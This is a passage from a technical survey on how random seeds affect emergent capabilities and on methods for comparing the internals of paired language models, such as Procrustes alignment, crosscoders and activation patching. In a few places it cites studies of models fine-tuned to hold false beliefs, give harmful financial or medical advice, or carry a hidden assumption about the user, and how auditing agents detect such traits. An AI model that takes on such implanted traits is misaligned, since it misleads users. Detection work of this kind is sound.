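The most thorough study of changing odds is *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026). They trained small transformers on addition, with 200 seeds at each model size, and on counting, with 250. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 and had to continue to 60. The researchers varied one setting, model size, by adding either layers or attention heads in each layer. Two models of different sizes wouldn't form a strict minimal pair, because their architectures differ, but the statistics apply to any setting.

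At many sizes, the accuracies fell into a high cluster and a low one. When Zhao and colleagues tracked each seed across sizes, accuracy jumped suddenly for some seeds and rose almost in a straight line for others. The same seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws, and its shape isn't a lasting property of the seed. A curve jumps when one draw comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one.

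For addition, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain model size. The mean and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more smoothly, except between two and three layers. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two heads per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied the width instead. They interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. This minimum was well below the size at which most seeds succeeded, so the task had separate thresholds for possible and typical success.

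A claim that success is impossible below some size needs many seeds. If none of n runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 63% for three runs, 26% for ten and 1.5% for 200.

The counting task shows why the success rate and the quality of successful runs belong on separate plots. As the networks got wider, mean accuracy fell and then rose. Among runs with at least 50% accuracy, the mean rose throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance of success. A logistic curve would fit such data badly because the odds of success fall and then rise.

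#### Qwen models and multiple-choice questions

Pretraining hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues simulated new seeds. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, using 80 random reinitializations for each mixture. The architecture stays fixed while the share of MMLU questions varies, so this experiment is much closer to a minimal-pair study.

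With 5% MMLU data, most of the 80 models scored near 0%. Random guessing would give 25%, so these models weren't answering in the required format. With 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% while another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around or above 25%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is three times larger, reached that level consistently with only 10%. The smaller model's improvement therefore came mostly from learning to answer in the right format, although models that scored above 25% had also recovered some knowledge.

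The two clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss, which gives credit for near misses. Zhao and colleagues checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest distribution with a single peak, and found p < 0.001. With 5% MMLU data, the loss also showed clusters among low-scoring models that were not visible in the accuracy scores. But the ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so a researcher who watched only the training loss would have had little warning of the split.

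The reinitialized models shared most of their starting weights, so the spread among independently pretrained models could differ. Still, the networks in the addition experiments were all trained from scratch, and they also formed two clusters under a continuous error measure.

These results show that a continuous metric doesn't always turn a jump into a smooth trend, as skeptics of emergence suggest it will, because individual runs can end up in different states. They also count against the view that an ability appears at a fixed scale, since smaller models can sometimes acquire it too. Schaeffer and colleagues may still be right about the jumps they examined, but they had only one model at each of four sizes in the GPT-3 family, so their data can't show how much the results would vary across seeds.

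Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a small transformer that generalizes only when its training tasks are diverse enough. Their theory explains this threshold by how fast different subcircuits learn, rather than by limited capacity for memorization. It also accounts for the two kinds of solution that appear near the threshold. This suggests that small random differences matter most when the subcircuits learn at nearly equal speeds.

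### Failures that are only late

A run that looks like a failure may just need more time. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether Pythia language models could continue a repeated pattern. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. By the end of training, all ten seeds had learned the task at the two largest sizes, but some seeds at the smaller sizes had not. The seeds that learned it did so at widely varying steps, and the probability of the right token jumped abruptly when they did.

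The timing of success can vary between seeds even when all of them succeed. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained tiny networks to add numbers modulo 10. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples first and learns to handle new ones only much later. With a weight decay of 0.1, all ten seeds grokked between about epoch 320 and epoch 760 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A study that stopped at epoch 500 could have reported one cluster of successes and another of failures, although every run would have succeeded with more training.

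The remedy is to continue at least some of the failed runs and record whether and when each run succeeds. If the setting changes only the time to success, the two models of a pair may be the same kind of network at different stages. Timing doesn't always differ much between runs, though. Barez and colleagues cite a study of training runs with different seeds in which capabilities mostly emerged at similar stages, with a few clear exceptions.

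### The arithmetic of luck

Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates at the two values of the setting. If the runs are independent, a single pair shows the expected contrast, with a failure at λ₁ and a success at λ₂, with probability

(1 − p₁) p₂.

If both values of the setting succeed half the time, a quarter of single pairs would look like a discovery even though the setting did nothing. Even if the setting fully determined the outcome, one pair would give a likelihood ratio of only 4 to 1 for that explanation over two coin flips.

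Choosing which pair to report makes this worse. With the same coin-flip odds, a researcher who trains five pairs and reports the best one has a 76% chance of finding the expected contrast in at least one of them. This mistake is easy to make because the most striking pair is the natural one to study in detail.

Fisher's exact test takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the two values at least as unevenly as observed. Three successes in three runs against none in three gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10, and four in four against none in four gives 0.029. Near a threshold, though, there is usually a mix of successes and failures at each value. Eight successes in ten against two in ten gives 0.023, while seven against three gives 0.18. At success rates of 70% and 30%, it takes about 20 runs at each value to get evidence similar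 to the eight-against-two result (14 against 6 gives 0.026).

Even ten runs at each value may not be enough. If the true success rates are 80% and 20%, an experiment of that size will give a p-value below 0.05 only about 64% of the time.

These calculations assume that the researcher chose the two values before seeing the runs. Someone who sweeps eight values and then tests the two neighboring values whose results differ most will tend to overestimate the effect, because luck helped make that difference the largest. The solution is to use the sweep only to choose the values, then test them on runs with new seeds.

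Runs forked from the same checkpoint may have correlated outcomes, so they need a slightly different calculation. It uses only the checkpoints from which one value succeeds and the other fails. If there are six such checkpoints and the same value succeeds from all of them, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁶ ≈ 0.03. With five, it is 0.06.

### How close to the threshold to sit

Moving the two values closer to the threshold reduces the side effects but makes the outcome depend more on luck. To quantify this tradeoff with the logistic curve, suppose the two values are equally far from the threshold, one on each side, with distance measured in widths w on the logarithmic scale.

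| Distance of each value from the threshold | Success rates | Single pairs with the expected contrast | Single pairs with the opposite contrast | Share of the variation in outcomes due to the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 width | 27% and 73% | 53% | 7% | 21% |
| 2 widths | 12% and 88% | 78% | 1.4% | 58% |
| 3 widths | 5% and 95% | 91% | 0.2% | 82% |

At one width, most of the variation in outcomes comes from the seed. Two or three widths seems a good compromise when the transition is narrow enough that the setting still changes little. If the transition is broad, the researcher can't have both a close pair and a clear contrast, and will need more seeds or control arms for the side effects. A low noise floor in the models' internals doesn't remove this problem if their behavior still splits across seeds.

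A network close to the threshold may also contain two methods at partial strength. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) found networks with middling test accuracy near the dataset size at which generalization takes over from memorization. One such network reached about 70% after training on about 2,000 examples. Networks that had already generalized fell to 70% only when training continued on just 800 to 1,000 examples. The study concluded that the critical size is an "oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits form. The threshold for forked runs may therefore differ from the threshold for runs that start from scratch, so the sweep should use the same starting point as the final pair.

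Middling scores don't always mean a run is close to switching. Zhao and colleagues also trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. On test sentences that separate the rules, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while six-layer models split, with most at 100% and some at 0%. Zhao and colleagues think the smaller models lacked the capacity to learn either rule consistently. Two typical runs from opposite clusters are probably easier to interpret in a first comparison of internals than a run in the middle.

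### Siblings with opposite outcomes

A sweep near the threshold also produces pairs of runs with the same settings but different random seeds, in which one run succeeded and the other failed. These pairs require no extra training. Both runs had the same weight decay, for example, so weight decay can't have directly given one of them smaller weights. Any internal difference that consistently separates successes from failures is a good candidate for what produces the behavior.

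Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, with 15 runs for each of 18 combinations of settings. The 15 runs paired five sets of initial weights with three data orders. The training strings fit both a counting rule, under which a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a nesting rule, which also requires the parentheses to be properly nested. Every model scored at least 99% on strings like those in training. Li and colleagues then tested the models on strings with equal numbers but improper nesting, such as "))((())(". Among models with two or three layers, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule, depending on both the settings and the seed.

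Some models had attention heads that tracked where a string broke the nesting rule. Li and colleagues could detect these heads using only ordinary strings, and models that had them were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. The heads helped predict this even after accounting for the models' settings. But when Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, accuracy under the nesting rule fell in models with one type of tracking head and rose in models with another. Heads of the second type had apparently lowered that accuracy, even though having them predicted that a model would follow the rule. So a difference between successful and failed siblings can be a reliable sign of the behavior without helping to produce it.

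Opposite-outcome siblings also can't show what the setting does, because it is the same in both. To connect an internal feature Z to the setting, a researcher has to count how often Z forms at each value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Z forms in 20% of runs at λ₁ and 80% at λ₂, and that at both values 95% of runs with Z succeed but only 5% of runs without it do. The success rates are then

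0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 23% at λ₁

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77% at λ₂.

The change in how often Z forms would account for the whole difference in success rates, though Z might be only a marker for the real cause. If runs with Z succeeded much more often at λ₂ than at λ₁, the setting would also have to affect success in some other way.

The most informative design therefore keeps both successes and failures from both values. If successes differ from failures in the same way at both λ₁ and λ₂, that difference is associated with the behavior. A difference between λ₁ and λ₂ that appears among both successes and failures is more likely to be a side effect of the setting. Comparing the successes at λ₁ with those at λ₂ is also useful, because the rare runs that succeed at the unfavorable value may have found a different method. In Li and colleagues' experiment, weight decay made two-layer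 models more likely to follow the nesting rule but three-layer models more likely to follow the counting rule. The effect of one setting can thus reverse when another changes, so a result from one pair may not hold at a different depth.

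## Comparing the internals of the two models

After a sweep, a researcher has several models on each side of the threshold and can list what differs inside them. The list will be long regardless of what the setting did, so the researcher first needs to test each comparison method on pairs of siblings at both values of the setting. Only differences larger than those between siblings are candidates for the cause of the behavior.

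### Putting two models in the same coordinates

Many methods subtract one model's weights or activations from the other's, which makes sense only if each coordinate means the same thing in both models. In a transformer, each token has a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Rotating all these vectors and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged, so two independent runs can hold the same information in different directions. Forked runs start with the same coordinate system and usually keep much of it.

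An orthogonal Procrustes fit finds the rotation that best lines up two models. The researcher runs both on the same text and records their activations at one layer in matrices A₁ and A₂, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher computes

R = argmin over orthogonal O of ‖A₂O − A₁‖_F,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The answer takes one matrix factorization: if A₂ᵀA₁ = UΣVᵀ is a singular value decomposition, then R = UVᵀ. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so the fit can't stretch one model's activations to resemble the other's.

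*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine Pythia-70m language models, each trained from a different seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model to learn a large dictionary of feature directions and rebuild each activation as a sum of a few of them. McCann then tested the dictionary on the other models by measuring explained variance, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and negative values are worse than that. The average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and it was negative from the middle of the network onward. After a Procrustes rotation to align the models' activations, the scores were 0.85 to 0.99.

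The rotations looked random. Any rotation R of d coordinates satisfies ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R), and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so its expected distance from the identity is about √(2d). For Pythia-70m, which has 512 coordinates, that distance is 32. McCann measured an average of 31.99, so these models seem to share essentially no coordinates.

Explained variance overstates how well individual features carry over. On a much smaller transformer trained on strings of brackets, McCann also fed the dictionary random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the dictionary still explained 94% to 98% of the variance. Aligning the overall shape of two sets of activations may therefore be enough for a high score. A stricter test is whether the same feature is active on the same tokens in both models. Across the Pythia models, rotation raised the average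 correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, which is a large improvement but far from a full match.

There is less evidence on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior. McCann built three on one Pythia model and applied them unchanged to the others, where they shifted the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. This is consistent with mismatched coordinates. McCann predicts that the vectors would transfer if they were rotated first, but the Pythia experiment shows only that they fail without rotation.

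Coordinates can also drift within a run. McCann compared one Pythia model at steps 3,000 and 143,000. A dictionary from the early checkpoint scored 0.91 on its own activations and −0.86 on the later ones, but applying a rotation R raised the second score to 0.73. The distance of R from the identity was 16.81, so tr(R)/d = 1 − 16.81²/1,024 ≈ 0.72, compared with 1 for no rotation and about 0 for unrelated runs. This result covers one layer of one model, but it suggests that two forks need checking for drift if they train for a long time after the split.

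To check whether the two models need to be aligned, a researcher can apply one model's dictionary to the other without any rotation. If the score barely drops, it's better not to rotate, because a fitted rotation could hide a change that the setting made to a feature's direction. If a rotation is necessary, the researcher should fit it on some texts and test it on others, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters and can easily overfit a small sample.

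### Activation differences on the same inputs

Once two models share coordinates, the simplest comparison is subtraction. For an input x, let

δ(x) = h₂(x) − h₁(x),

where h₁ and h₂ are the two models' activations at the same layer and token. Averaging δ over many inputs gives one direction per layer. A researcher can translate that direction into the tokens it makes more likely, or add it to a model's activations and read what the model writes.

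The typical false positive is a constant shift unrelated to the behavior, such as a change in writing style or in the size of all activations. Subtracting the average δ on inputs where the two models behave alike from the average δ on inputs where they behave differently removes this shift. If the setting produces the difference, δ should also point in a similar direction across several pairs forked from one checkpoint, while the differences between siblings should not.

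#### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Sometimes the constant shift is itself informative. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned to have one odd trait. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some gave bad medical or financial advice, and one expressed a love of cats. The team ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

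The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but when the researchers translated the differences into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model and the kind of trait. They also added a difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice, and when they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk to make returns.

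To measure how useful this information was, they gave it to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send prompts to both models. With five prompts, the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. When the agents had to describe the purpose in more detail, the figures were 30% and 1%.

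Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Their evidence is that undoing the shift made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. The team kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 samples of pretraining text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the traces considerably. With 80,000, adding the difference during generation produced text about as unrelated to the fine-tuning topic as normal output, although a few relevant tokens still appeared for Qwen3 1.7B. Mixing in pretraining text can also weaken the trait being trained. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 added samples reduced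 the traces to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

This helps explain why narrowly fine-tuned models are unusually easy to compare. Split the difference into its average and the part that depends on the input:

δ(x) = b + v(x), where v averages to zero.

Narrow fine-tuning produces a large b, which a researcher can find with almost any text. Training on varied data mostly changes how a model responds to particular inputs, so b is small and the important differences are in v, which a researcher can find only with inputs that bring them out. As expected, the team found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many topics. A comparison method that works well on narrow models may therefore do much worse on others.

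For a minimal pair, b can reflect a difference that doesn't explain the behavior. Suppose two models train on the same bad medical advice, one of them with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model. Both will probably shift toward medicine, but the penalized model will shift less. The difference between them will then point toward medicine, even if something else explains why only one of them gives harmful answers on other subjects. Mixing pretraining data into the training set would reduce this problem, provided the behavior still appears.

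### Differences of weights and adapters

For two forked models, a researcher can also subtract the weights directly. For each weight matrix, ΔW = W₂ − W₁ has a singular value decomposition

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each term means that activations along the direction vᵢ now produce an extra output along uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. If a few terms dominate, they are a short list of candidates. This comparison uses no input text, so badly chosen prompts can't hide a difference.

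Fine-tuning often trains a LoRA adapter, a small addition BA to a frozen weight matrix, where B and A are thin matrices of rank r. The difference between two adapted models is then B₂A₂ − B₁A₁, which has rank at most 2r. Comparisons should use the products rather than the separate factors, because very different factors can give the same product. For any invertible r × r matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the model unchanged.

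The typical false positive is a large change in weights that the model doesn't use. In McCann's bracket model, two of the eight attention heads had almost no effect on the loss, although their output weights were as large as those of some working heads. These two heads accounted for a substantial part of the weight difference between seeds but almost none of the difference in behavior.

Weight decay would make this worse, because it keeps shrinking weights that receive no gradient. After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, these weights are at about 37% of their original size if weight decay is 0.10, and about 30% if it is 0.12. Unused weights would then differ in the same way in every pair, so the difference would pass a comparison with siblings despite having no effect on behavior. Ranking changes by the average size of ΔW·x over real activations x would partly fix this, but it would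 still count changes that later layers don't use.

Weight subtraction works poorly for unrelated runs, even after an attempt to align them. McCann searched for the rotation and the reordering of heads and neurons that would bring pairs of bracket models closest together. The models behaved almost identically, and in this set of runs they shared their input and output weights. But the largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix was 0.26 to 0.30, hundreds of times the 0.001 threshold McCann had set in advance. Many different weights can produce the same activations up to a rotation.

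### Separate dictionaries

Activation and weight differences are directions, each of which may mix several concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce a list of features that is easier to read. The obvious procedure is to train one autoencoder on each model, match the features between them, and inspect those that have no match.

According to Barez and colleagues, dictionaries trained on the same activations with different seeds often share fewer than 50% of their features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable across seeds, while rare ones vary a lot. If half of a 10,000-feature dictionary has no match in a second dictionary of the same model, a comparison of two models will produce thousands of "new" features even if the models are identical. Before comparing the models, a researcher can measure this instability by training two dictionaries on each model and matching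 them with each other.

The usual way of matching features, by the cosine similarity of their directions, is also questionable. If two models differ by a random rotation, even identical features should point in unrelated directions, and the best match among 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.2. McCann's Pythia dictionaries had an average best match of 0.91 to 0.93. Scores this high probably come from something other than shared features, such as the dictionaries starting from the same random values and staying close to them. Checking whether two features are active on the same tokens avoids this problem.

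For forked models, it's usually better to train one dictionary on the shared checkpoint and apply it to both. Each feature then has the same definition in the two models, so the researcher can compare how strongly it activates in each. However, a concept missing from the checkpoint's dictionary can't appear in the results. Another option is to train a dictionary directly on δ(x), so that it uses all its capacity to represent what differs between the models.

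In the stage-wise method of Bricken and colleagues, as Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers adapt the dictionary to the original model with the new data, the fine-tuned model with the old data, and the fine-tuned model with the new data. A feature that appears only in the last case probably comes from the fine-tuning rather than from a change of text alone.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which avoids matching two dictionaries by training one on both models at once. Each entry in it, called a latent, has a single activation but a separate direction for each model. For latent j,

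fⱼ = ReLU(e₁ⱼ·h₁ + e₂ⱼ·h₂ + cⱼ),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and the vectors e₁ⱼ and e₂ⱼ read from the two models. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own directions:

ĥ₁ = Σⱼ fⱼd₁ⱼ + b₁ and ĥ₂ = Σⱼ fⱼd₂ⱼ + b₂.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active latents small:

½‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖ + ½‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖ + μ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖d₁ⱼ‖ + ‖d₂ⱼ‖).

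Because each model has its own directions, the two models don't need to share coordinates.

If a latent helps to rebuild only the second model, d₁ⱼ should shrink to zero. The decoder-norm test uses this to sort latents:

Δⱼ = ½[(‖d₂ⱼ‖ − ‖d₁ⱼ‖) / max(‖d₁ⱼ‖, ‖d₂ⱼ‖) + 1].

A value near 0 suggests that only the first model has the feature, a value near 1 suggests that only the second has it, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both models have it.

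#### How shared features come to look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty makes this test fail.

In complete shrinkage, a feature is present in both models but weaker in one, and the penalty pushes the weaker direction all the way to zero. A simplified case shows how. Fix the latent's activation at 1, use squared error, and let a be the feature's true strength in a model. The best norm n minimizes

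(a − n)² + μn,

which gives n = a − μ/2, or zero if a is below μ/2. With μ = 0.5, a feature of strength 0.2 in the first model and 1 in the second gets norms of 0 and 0.75. Its Δ is 1, so it looks entirely new. This is a particular danger for minimal pairs, where a setting may well strengthen an existing feature rather than create one.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature with two latents, one for each model. A shared latent adds f(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖) to the penalty, and two exclusive latents add the same amount, f‖d₁‖ + f‖d₂‖, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one from each model, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so the models may have represented the same concept but used it on different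 inputs.

#### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For a latent that seems exclusive to the second model, they take its direction d₂ⱼ and find the multiple β that best fits some target yᵢ in each model:

minimize Σᵢ ‖βfⱼ(xᵢ)d₂ⱼ − yᵢ‖².

The ratio ν = β₁/β₂ is near 0 if the feature is truly exclusive to one model and near 1 if both models have it equally. A high ratio indicates complete shrinkage when it is computed on what the other latents fail to reconstruct, and latent decoupling when it is computed on the reconstruction itself.

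They also replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the n·k strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. This removes the penalty that pushed the directions toward zero. It also discourages splitting a feature between two latents, since that uses two of the n·k places instead of one.

They compared the two crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time.

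| Result of the decoder-norm test | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only (Δ below 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (Δ from 0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat model only (Δ above 0.9) | 3,176 | 134 |

Latent scaling showed that most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents were not specific to the chat model, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 were. When Minder and colleagues instead took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, more of them passed the latent-scaling test than in the L1 crosscoder, whatever cutoff they used for the test. A strict cutoff on Δ therefore discards many real differences, and it seems better to rank the latents by Δ and check them with latent scaling.

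The surviving latents were easy to interpret. Some responded to requests for harmful instructions, some to false statements by the user, and others to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark where a message begins or ends. The two models in a minimal pair have usually had the same chat training, so most such features should appear as shared.

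BatchTopK has its own weaknesses. It favors shared latents, because a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error more than one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. It can therefore miss subtle differences. The crosscoder also doesn't show whether training created a feature or only changed when an existing one is active. Patching all of its latents into the base model's activations closed only 59% of the gap to the chat model's output over full responses, so the dictionary was missing a sizable part of the difference between the two models.

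*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses the bias toward shared features by reserving part of the dictionary for what differs between the models. It found a latent relevant to the known behavior in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested. A rival design, DSF, succeeded in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five. The results are encouraging, but narrow fine-tuning is the easiest case, and the score doesn't include false alarms.

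Crosscoders may also be harder to interpret when the models are less closely related. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a standard language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The decoder norms didn't form the three clear groups usually seen with a base model and its fine-tuned version. Two unrelated runs with the same architecture fall between these cases, so the cutoffs from Gemma may not apply to them.

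The number of apparently exclusive latents is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a crosscoder finds 134 for two models with different settings and 120 for two siblings, the setting may have produced very few of the 134. Training a crosscoder took about ten GPU-hours for a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, so it is practical to train one for each of several sibling pairs.

### What outputs alone can show

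Looking inside the models is unnecessary if their answers already reveal the difference. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that need only the models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts from real users, not their internals. The first has a language model describe how each pair of responses differs, then groups similar descriptions and summarizes each group. The second feeds the responses to a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often in one model's responses.

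On 500 new prompts, the two methods were about equally accurate. The simpler one gave broader descriptions, such as a greater use of tables, while the other gave more specific ones, such as the use of particular punctuation marks. When applied to a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice. Whenever this advice appeared, it correctly identified the fine-tuned model, but it appeared in only 3.4% of cases, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the simpler method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

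In a minimal pair, the main thing to look for is a side effect of the changed setting. The researcher already knows the behavior that separates the two models, but may not know that one of them also writes much shorter answers. An internal comparison would probably pick up features related to length, which are easy to mistake for the cause of the behavior. It makes sense to compare the outputs first, then choose inputs on which the two models' answers have similar length and style.

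Both methods missed a hidden assumption. Researchers had fine-tuned a version of Gemma to assume that the user was female, but its answers to these prompts almost never showed this. Kempf and colleagues think access to the internals could plausibly have revealed it, though they didn't test this. The results of Minder, Slocum and colleagues make their suggestion more plausible, since an agent did much better with activation differences than by chatting, at least on narrowly fine-tuned models.

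Comparing the models' internals is most useful when a difference between them rarely shows in their answers, or when the behavior is known but the mechanism that produces it is not.

### Choosing a method

The choice of comparison method depends mostly on how much training the two models share. A shared seed does little to keep runs from diverging, so same-seed runs from scratch need the same precautions as unrelated runs, unless a dictionary from one model works on the other without rotation.

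| Pair | Sibling pairs to compare first | Main methods | Cautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forked from one checkpoint | Forks with the same setting but different data orders | Activation differences; weight or adapter differences; one dictionary from the shared checkpoint; then a BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling | Check for drift in the coordinates after long training |
| Same seed, trained from scratch | Runs with the same setting and either new seeds or a tiny change to the initial weights | Procrustes fit, then activation differences; BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling | Subtract weights only if the loss barrier between the models is near zero |
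| Unrelated runs | Several independent runs at each value of the setting | BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling; Procrustes fit, then activation differences | Don't subtract weights; keep only differences that recur across many pairs |

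## Testing whether an internal difference causes the behavior

Suppose a comparison shows that an attention head is strongly active in one model and almost inactive in the other. Even if siblings never differ this much, the head is only a candidate cause until someone intervenes on it.

### Patching between models

Activation patching means replacing an internal value during a forward pass and measuring how the output changes. It usually involves one model and two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes running the model on a clean prompt and saving its activations, running it on a corrupted prompt, and then running it on the corrupted prompt again with one saved activation in place. With a minimal pair, the researcher keeps the prompt the same and takes the saved activation from the other model.

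Call the model without the behavior A, the model with it B, and their weights θ_A and θ_B. The researcher runs B on a prompt, saves the candidate component's activation, and inserts it into A at the same place. The rest of A then runs as usual. The recovered share is

R = [B(θ_A patched) − B(θ_A)] / [B(θ_B) − B(θ_A)].

R is 0 if the patch had no effect and 1 if it closed the whole gap between the models. Suppose A gives harmful answers 2% of the time and B gives them 62% of the time. Patching one head's activations from B into A raises A's rate to 44%, so R = (44 − 2) / (62 − 2) = 0.70. Patching in the same head's activations from a sibling of A raises the rate only to 5%, so R = (5 − 2) / 60 = 0.05.

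Patching in an activation from any other model may disturb A and make it misbehave, even if the activation is unrelated to the behavior being tested. The sibling patch controls for this because its activation also comes from another model, but one without the behavior. A second control, which Barez and colleagues recommend for tests of this kind, is to patch randomly chosen components of the same total size.

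Barez and colleagues also warn that R can be unstable. If A's rate were 2%, B's 4% and the patched model's 5%, R would be 1.5, although the patch had raised the rate by only 3 percentage points. Even in a minimal pair, the gap between A and B on a single prompt can be close to zero, so it's safer to average the behavior over all prompts before dividing. The result also depends on the choice of B(θ). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that measuring probabilities can miss components that hurt performance, so it's worth repeating the test with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

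#### Early uses and newer ones

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced patching between models to explain why training on arithmetic also made a model better at tracking objects. Llama-7B read which objects were in which of seven boxes, then had to name the contents of one box. It was right 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. In Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 attention heads did as well as the whole model. The same heads accounted for most of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, reaching 72% to 73% on their own.

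Prakash and colleagues then patched groups of heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Patching the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, so R was about 1. Patching the heads that pass along the object's position also raised accuracy considerably. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism. But the fetching heads come last in the chain, so their activations include any improvements made earlier in it. In the extreme case, replacing everything that enters the output layer would give an R of 1 for almost any behavior.

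*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows how patching can rule out a plausible candidate. Replacing only a base model's Fourier-plane coordinates, a small part of its activations, with those of a fine-tuned model raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%. Replacing its activations along a different small set of directions, those where the two models differed most, raised accuracy to 73.0%. Sixteen such directions were enough to reach 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. These percentages are higher than R would be, because they include the accuracy the base model already had. For example, if the base model scored 36% and the fine-tuned model 80%, reaching 92% of the fine-tuned model's score would give an R of about 0.85.

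#### Late changes that depend on earlier ones

A component from B may have little effect in A because A's earlier layers don't supply the input it needs. To test for this, Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, cut a base model A and its fine-tuned descendant B at the same layer and combined their halves in all four ways. Let Y(early, late) be the logit of the token B prefers minus the logit of the token A prefers. The effect of switching to B's late layers is

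Δ_A = Y(A, B) − Y(A, A) after A's early layers

Δ_B = Y(B, B) − Y(B, A) after B's early layers.

The interaction C = Δ_B − Δ_A measures how much B's late layers depend on its own early ones.

| Fine-tuned model | Δ_A | Δ_B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on math prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

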